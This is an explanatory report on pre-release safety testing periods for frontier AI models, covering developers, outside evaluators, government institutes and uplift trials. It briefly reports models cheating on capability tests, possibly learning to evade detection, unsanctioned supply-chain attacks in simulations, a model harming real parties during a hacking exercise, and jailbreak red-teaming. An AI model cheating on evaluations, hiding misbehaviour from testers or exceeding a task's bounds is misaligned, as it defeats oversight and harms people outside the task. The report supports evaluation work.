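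OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after testers had up to six months with it. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, adds that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. A one-week test would probably have missed them. But the testers had few existing tests to draw on, and they presumably spent some of the six months working out what to look for.

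In 2024, OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The company had set the launch date first and scheduled the testing to fit it, which supporters of a minimum testing period want to prevent.

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups recently had just days for their evaluations. One person who knew about the tests of the forthcoming o3 model told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Some testers expected to have less than a week before o3's launch, which came five days after the article appeared.

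OpenAI's testing methods also drew complaints. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, which involve custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts, but had run them only on older, less capable models. Its o3-mini safety report gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model.

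OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

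The reply is convincing for question sets and many agent tasks, which a developer can rerun on each new model with little extra work. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which faster automated tests don't replace. The comparison between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change, since it uses the longest testing period for GPT-4 and the shortest ones for o3.

### Testing times since 2023

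Most of the 2025 figures in the table come from Charnock and colleagues and from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected dates from system cards. The table leaves out government institutes. Where a cell is blank, the developer or tester may still have given the detail in a longer document.

| Model | Tester | Time | Version tested | Safeguards | Limits on the test |
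|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Up to six months | | | |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | About ten days | | | Could not put an upper bound on ability |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, for some | | | Less thorough than before, according to sources |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | | | |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Several outside groups | | Early checkpoints | On and off, in cyber and biology | |
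| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | | | Seven tasks were ambiguous or lacked something the model needed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | 42 days from first staff use to limited release | Several snapshots | With and without refusal training | Oversights discovered late |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | | Pre-release snapshot | | |
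| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | | Final checkpoint and a version without refusals | On and off | No robust measurement, because of cheating |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | | Several checkpoints and a version without refusals | Biology filters off | The launch candidate refused some tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Four red-teaming groups | Over a month, from 3 June | Copy of the product | On | |
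| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | 25 days from first warning to conclusion | | | Existing automated tests could not settle its level |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | | | | |

Anthropic said testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged on "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". Testing time was also short for its next two Opus models, which government testers had for between three working days and eight days.

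### How OpenAI works with outside testers

OpenAI described its arrangements for outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), seven months after the Financial Times article. Outside groups usually test early checkpoints using their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined hacking, scheming, wet-lab planning and long autonomous work, among other things. Cyber and biology testers had access to the model with and without its safeguards, and several groups could also read its chain of thought.

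OpenAI also asked subject specialists to test a helpful-only version of GPT-5 on biological scenarios of their own. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much a novice.

OpenAI had outsiders review its method for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than repeat the tests. The company had fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could raise it to the High level in biology or cyber. Few outside groups have the computing power and expertise to do this. The reviewers read test results and sent recommendations over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response. In its account, OpenAI gives no other testing period and promises testers no minimum time.

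The account includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which may help explain why testers disclose so little about how much time they had. Evaluators must get written approval before they publish, and the contract terms are confidential. If a contract fixes the length of access, an evaluator may need OpenAI's permission to reveal it. Results from a checkpoint that is never released can also stay confidential after launch.

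OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says this review led to no changes in its conclusions. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Claude Mythos Preview

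Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its partners received it, but it is less clear how much of that time outside evaluators had.

METR tested a pre-release snapshot of the model, mainly to see whether it could automate AI research. The notes page *METR*, which covers the system card, describes a task based on unpublished machine-learning work. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the same ideas.

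METR also found that the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, none of which the score of four out of five would have shown.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a testing period for one part of the outside work. Four private red-teaming groups started on 3 June and spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests.

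They had 23 days before the limited release and 36 before the general one. The EU Code gives 20 working days as an example. The first period is slightly shorter than that and the second is longer, so whether the test looks short depends on which release counts as the launch.

During testing, the groups could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and its classifier labels, which real attackers could not. OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. Yet the UK's AISI, testing separately, often developed new universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks within hours. Even a month of testing can't show that no weaknesses remain.

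OpenAI does not say how long the groups that assessed the model's capabilities had to test it. METR had better access in some ways than in 2024, when it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used to train o1. This time, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex agent software. It also provided a "railfree" version of the model, which has no filters or trained refusals. METR still could not robustly measure the model's time horizon because the model cheated.

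METR also warns that future models may misbehave less in tests only because they have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

#### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the expected launch version and its railfree counterpart. SecureBio used four question sets, agent tasks such as protein design, and open-ended sessions with its specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics.

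The launch candidate outscored every human expert on all four question sets, and on three of them it also outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested. Its largest gain was on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. It scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio ran this test at least ten times, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

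In one agent task, a model had to design genetic sequences to get past the screening used by DNA-synthesis companies. The launch candidate refused, even with the filters off. The railfree version set a new high score by finding a known method that evaded one commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

In the open-ended sessions, the specialists found that the model without guardrails gave experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but that a person still had to make up for the model's poor judgment.

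SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%, and it responded correctly to 99% of harmless ones. OpenAI had said it would continue testing during the limited release. A staged release can therefore give testers extra time before the public gets a model, provided the developer is willing to delay the wider launch if testers find a serious problem.

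#### Limits other than time

Some of the gaps in the GPT-5.6 tests had little to do with a lack of time. The security company Irregular could not run exactly the same number of hacking challenges on each model because it sometimes lacked the necessary devices. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because it had trouble adapting the test to its systems.

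Developers can also change a model after the testers finish. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna in ChatGPT under the same names, while Codex users kept getting the July versions. OpenAI assessed the new versions and again treated them as High in cyber and biology. But METR and SecureBio had tested an earlier version of Sol, so a reader who knows only the model's name can't tell whether their results apply to the version in use.

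### Later Anthropic models

METR also tested Claude Mythos 5, an earlier member of the same family as Mythos 5.1. In the summary of each model's system card, Anthropic reports in one sentence that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own conclusions about AI research. A reader can't tell from these sentences how long METR had to test either model.

The missing detail about testing time matters more as models approach capability thresholds, because evidence from longer testing could more easily overturn a close judgment. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

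METR published its own report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Such stand-alone reports have become less common. METR lists nine for 2025, six of them produced with developers, and two for 2026. It has put much of its effort this year into assessing whole companies, so the drop does not mean it is testing less. But the public now learns about more of its work on individual models from the developers' system cards.

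### Have testing periods become longer or shorter?

The figures don't form a clear trend. Some testers went from having months with GPT-4 to days with o3. METR had slightly longer with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with o1-preview, and the red-teaming groups for GPT-5.6 Sol had over a month. But those groups were searching for jailbreaks, so their time can't make up for a shorter period for measuring capabilities.

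There is better evidence that it has become harder to find out how much time was allowed for capability tests. The time METR had with o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is public, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not state how long it had. Outside testers often received more access in 2026 than in 2024, including to final checkpoints, versions without refusals and the model's reasoning. Published accounts describe this access in detail but give much less information about how long testers had.

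The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that some companies had published no reports for their flagship models or had included too little about biology and chemistry to be useful. Companies that invite outsiders and publish the results may allow more time than companies that do neither. But people who think they were rushed have more reason to talk to a newspaper, which could make short periods seem more common than they are.

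Even accurate figures for testing time would be hard to compare across years, because automation lets testers do more in a day. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take about a month on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000. Experience also saves time. OpenAI says its regular red-teamers already know its systems and rules, so they don't start from scratch with each model.

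But some tests take longer as models improve. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for flaws in widely used software for several days at a time. Runs that long would have been pointless with a model that lost track of its work after an hour.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological question sets in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under one of the checklist's 28 criteria, developers should report how much time their safety team, or whoever else is most relevant, had to consider the results before deployment.

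A developer gets partial credit for any statement about this time. For full credit, it must give a rough figure, as a range of dates, a number of days or an amount of full-time staff work. In the standard's invented example, a company finishes its tests by 23 December, and its evaluation team has from 1 to 15 January to discuss the results and recommend what to do. The company releases the model on 25 January.

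The criterion covers the time spent interpreting results, not the time spent testing. The team in the example could have run its tests for three months or only three days. Other criteria cover the exact version tested and the safeguards in place. For one of them, a developer gets full credit only if it describes how hard testers tried to get around those safeguards, for instance by stating how long they spent. None covers how long outside evaluators had access to the model.

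STREAM also grades disclosure, not the quality of testing, so a developer could earn full credit by reporting that its team had two hours. McCaslin and colleagues consider testing periods of only hours or days a sign of rushed risk management. But a developer that had to publish the figure might allow more time to avoid embarrassment.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. None of the reports met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-reported test for o3 met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

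Reed and colleagues focus their discussion of the gaps on missing example questions, incomplete descriptions of elicitation, and developers' failure to say what evidence would have changed their conclusions. They do not single out the criterion on time. Their sample is small and dates from spring 2025, and they have the impression that reports have become more detailed over the years.

The length of a testing period means little without details of the method, because the format of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between two models. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct option, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later used a harder format, in which a model has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

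Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold test questions or elicitation methods, which could help an attacker or a competitor. Testers' start and finish dates would be of little use to either, and OpenAI has already published a start date for its GPT-5.6 red-teamers.

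## How long government institutes have had to test models

Government institutes test models before release by agreement with developers, so the developer largely decides when an institute gets a model and how long it has to test it. The institutes can do some things that private evaluators can't, such as testing in classified settings and asking intelligence staff to judge the results.

### The joint tests of 2024

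In the autumn of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards resisted attack. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

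Staff first ran draft tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and environments, ran the full set, and reviewed the results.

The biology results show how much a test's set-up can affect its outcome. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester who only had time to run the questions without tools would have concluded that the model was worse than experts on sequences. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

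US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. This time they covered three domains, leaving out safeguards. The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and METR found similar problems in its tests of o1. Staff changed the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set and then ran everything again. They thought a version better suited to tools might still score higher.

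The two institutes used different cyber tasks and got different results for o1. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Cyber test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "technical non-expert" challenges | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges | 46% | 46% |

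o1 looks like a clear improvement in the US results, but is level with an existing model or slightly behind it in the British ones. The results could differ even if neither institute made a mistake, because a score of 45% on only 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the British set included 32 privately developed challenges that no model was likely to have seen in training. A developer that received only one set of results would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

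Both institutes spent much less on each model's attempts than they would have paid a person to do the tasks. They acknowledged that the results might understate what the models could do with a larger budget.

In describing their methods, the institutes mention "a limited period of access" before release but give no number of days. They expected ordinary users, who have more time, to find techniques that would improve the models' performance. They wrote that they could have reached firmer conclusions with more time, resources and agent designs, and by monitoring the models in use. They planned more extensive tests after release.

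In both reports, the institutes call their findings preliminary and partial, and tell readers not to treat them as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. This disclaimer was reasonable, since the institutes had measured abilities and, for Sonnet, safeguards, but not how likely anyone was to misuse the models. Anthropic and OpenAI each saw initial findings before launch and could act on them, but neither could fairly claim that two governments had cleared its model.

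### How many models the institutes have tested

By October 2024, UK AISI had reported results for four large language models and carried out several tests before release. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. UK AISI now has over 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access" to top models.

CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and a spokesperson said they were still running in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward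 safety* (2026).

Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part.

UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. It had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis. The leading American developers therefore have to find time for two governments before a launch.

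The two totals are not directly comparable because UK AISI counts models, while CAISI counts evaluations, which may include several of the same model and some done after release. If CAISI's count began with the joint Sonnet test, it has averaged about two evaluations a month. UK AISI averaged a little over one model a month from late 2023 to late 2025.

Testers can reach a high count even if each test is very short. The few public figures for how long government testers have had are low. They had between three working days and eight days with the two Opus models that followed Claude Sonnet 4.5. In eight days, a team can run existing tests and fix the worst faults, but it would struggle to fit in a second full round of testing, which o1 needed.

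Some tests also take longer than they used to. MLex reports that UK AISI broke the safeguards of every model it had tested by the end of 2025, but that this took 40 times longer than two years earlier. An attack that once took 15 minutes to find would now take 10 hours. An institute with a fixed number of days can try fewer attacks on each new model unless it automates the search. UK AISI published an automated method in February 2026.

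It has since released two tools that save time in other ways. One, optstop, keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable. The other, Transect, helps staff follow what an agent did and choose which parts of a transcript to read closely. Staff need this help because models sometimes cheat on tests. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

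### When the public sees the results

The start dates of government tests are rarely public, but the dates of launches and publications often are, and they have usually been less than a month apart.

| Model | Published by | Launch | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both institutes | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 | Both institutes | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
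| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | 7 April 2026 (limited) | By 20 April 2026 | At most 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |

When an institute publishes its findings after a model launches, customers, legislators and other scientists can't object before the launch. The findings may still have affected the launch, since the developer may have seen them earlier.

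The last entry, on the OpenAI model that earlier sections call Astra, covers behaviour more than ability. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. It did this more often than OpenAI's previous models. Institutes also publish on models they may have been unable to test early. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

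An incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how long a full analysis can take. UK AISI gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which the institute normally allowed at the time, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

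UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. On 23 October, 80 days later, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the causes. Anthropic's investigation covered one main transcript in depth and the other eight more briefly.

Such behaviour is easy to miss in a short test. If each run had an independent nine-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester would have had about a 21% chance of seeing the problem in one run and about a 69% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs. The tester would also have had to read the transcripts, because a model can retrieve the data and pass the test while attacking someone outside the test.

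UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described other changes to its security. Better containment takes effort to build and maintain, and an institute that has to rebuild its test environment after a developer hands over a model may lose several days. Doing this work between tests avoids most of that delay.

### The executive order of June 2026

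President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was his administration's first attempt to specify a number of days for testing before release. It called for a voluntary process in which developers would give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also provided for a classified benchmark of cyber ability. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, and describes the 30 days as coming before a "broader release".

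The difference in wording matters when a model is released in stages. If the period ends when trusted partners get the model, the government has up to 30 days with it before they do. If it ends at the general launch, banks and software companies may be using the model while the government is still testing it.

Developers can't train on a classified benchmark, even by accident, so a high score is less likely to come from remembered answers than it is on a public one. Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning which flaws the government considers serious. But outside scientists can't check the scoring, and a developer that disputes a result may not be able to see why its model failed or passed. These limits matter because models often cheat on tests. Classified work also needs cleared staff and separate computers, so an institute that isn't ready could spend part of its 30 days on preparation.

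#### Thirty days or ninety

A draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Supporters of the cut can point to how quickly developers now replace their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a 90-day review of the first had started on its launch date, it would still have been running when the second was ready. The company would have had to skip a version or have several in the queue.

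A voluntary process also needs companies to take part, and a developer that might accept a month's wait could refuse three, especially if its rivals were not waiting. Each month of review also delays defensive work, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can help companies fix them. Meanwhile, the developer has to protect the unreleased model from theft.

Thirty days are enough for most kinds of test. An institute with its tools ready could run agent tasks, expert probing and some custom elicitation in that time. Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

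The case for 90 days rests on the models that are hardest to test. OpenAI needed 25 days to determine whether Astra had reached its Critical level in cyber, using its own staff and computers and with full access to the model. A government team starting from nothing would have had almost no time within 30 days to check a surprising result, agree on what it meant, and warn the operators of systems at risk. With 90 days, it could also have attempted a small human trial, though not a long laboratory study.

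A longer period also lets testers follow up unexpected problems. The investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour took 80 days from the first public report, which would fit into 90 days but not 30. This is only weak support for a longer review, because neither UK AISI nor Anthropic had a release deadline, and they might have finished sooner with one.

A compromise would be to use 30 days for most models and extend the period when early results are worrying. Quick tests would determine which models got the longer review, as they do in OpenAI's framework. Under a voluntary process, though, the developer would have to agree to the extension when it had the most to lose.

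The American figure is weaker than the European one because the order's wording, "up to" 30 days, sets a maximum. A developer that offered the government five days would still be within the limit. The cut from 90 days therefore lowered the most time CAISI could expect, but may not have changed how much it received. If government testers normally get about a week, as they did with the two Opus models, even the full 30 days would be a large increase.

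### Government review of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on 26 June, 24 days after the order, which was too soon for a full 30-day review under the new process. OpenAI's executives told reporters that day that the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

The government had nonetheless asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to a source cited by CNN's Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. Two weeks earlier, the government had placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

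OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to the source for Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The first contact therefore came at least about two weeks before 26 June. But officials could have heard about the model's abilities, or read OpenAI's results, without testing it themselves. In a memo to staff, Altman called the limited rollout "not our preferred long term model" and said OpenAI would work with the government on a more sustainable approach.

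OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days later. Two weekends and a public holiday left federal staff with seven full working days in between. That would have been enough time to run a quick set of automated tests or check particular results from OpenAI, but not for a team that had just received the model to evaluate it thoroughly.

These accounts show that the government controlled who could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first, but not that CAISI tested it during those 13 days or that the wider launch depended on a test result. OpenAI's system card records UK AISI's work on jailbreaks, but that work tested the safeguards and isn't evidence for either claim.

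A week after the general launch, the two sides still described the arrangement differently. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was choosing which organisations got early access, a decision the companies had previously made. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle, which the White House described as voluntary.

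### The August framework and the September accord

On 4 August, the administration met technology companies to settle how it would review advanced models before release. It did not publish the resulting framework. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear when or whether the White House would release the details, or how it would enforce the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that gave CAISI ten days to test a model had followed the framework.

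giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the review would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make closed models, while Meta and Nvidia have been developing open ones.

The exemption leaves out open models, for which a test before release matters most because their developers can't correct a mistake once people have downloaded the weights. But open models have been less capable than the best closed ones. UK AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Reviewing closed models would therefore give some warning of what open models could soon do. That warning is getting shorter, since the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

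Since August, the administration has disclosed more about companies' duties than about its own tests. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 9 October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

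Auditors could eventually help with the problem of testing time by checking when a developer handed over a model and which version it was. But the deadlines announced so far apply to the companies' own controls and don't give CAISI a fixed number of days with a model.

### Which government tests first

In 2024, the American and British institutes tested the same models during the same period. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico first reported the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

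Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. One official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had never before left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. If that is right, any earlier policy of letting American reviewers go first had still left the British some time before launch. Some early coverage treated the decision as Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model. Anthropic said only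 that a set of American organisations had access to the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

When institutes test a model one after another, the second has less time unless the developer delays the launch. For example, if a developer shares a model 30 days before its planned release, the second institute has only the days left after the first finishes.

| Arrangement | US testing before launch | UK testing before launch | Delay to launch |
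|---|---|---|---|
| Both start together | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| US first, for 20 days | 20 days | 10 days | None |
| US first, for 30 days | 30 days | None | None |
| US first, then a full UK test | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

In the second arrangement, both institutes have less time to test. In the third, UK AISI can still test the model after launch, but the developer has less reason to wait for the results. The fourth keeps both tests at full length, but together they take 60 days, twice the maximum in the executive order.

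An institute that tests a model second gets a version closer to the one the public will use. If the first institute shares its notes, the second can also avoid known faults in the tools and concentrate on whatever looked most worrying. But the American institute may be unable to share results from a classified benchmark, and an institute that starts from another's conclusions provides a less independent check. The two sets of cyber results for o1 were useful partly because each team had chosen its own tasks.

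The security argument for American review first is reasonable when a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Each extra organisation with access gives someone another chance to steal or misuse the model, and the Mythos 5 incident happened in a British test. But British hospitals, banks and ministries run much of the same software as American ones, so a long delay would leave them exposed to flaws their government had not had a chance to look for. The two governments could share urgent findings immediately and let both institutes test in parallel under the same security rules.

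The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The change came too late for UK AISI to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

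## Whether slow tests finish in time to matter

More testing time helps only if the results arrive while they still apply. Developers now release new leading models every few months, so by the time a trial that takes most of a year ends, hardly anyone may still use the model it tested. Critics of slow testing conclude that a rough answer this week is more useful than a precise one next year. The problem is worst for human uplift trials, which take longer than any other common test.

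### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical steps involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

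The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result.

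The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis done after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, put the AI group's success rate at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

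In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks instead. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through question sets, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds mostly did one long coding or design task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so participants were not getting the most out of them.

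The UK's AISI commissioned a hacking trial from the research institute RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 people attempted three complete attacks, and half of the people had access to AI. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest one, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

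| Trial | Participants | Work with participants | Published | Age of models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | 153 | June–August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | o3: 10 months; GPT-5: 6 months |
| Biology on computers | 57 | Around May 2025 | February 2026 | o3: 10 months; Claude Opus 4: 9 months |
| Hacking | 157 | September 2025–January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | o3: 13 months; GPT-5: nearly 10 months |

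The objection that slow tests finish too late is strongest for the hacking trial, which tested GPT-5. Seven weeks before the trial's results came out, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Readers could learn little from the trial about what a novice might do with that model.

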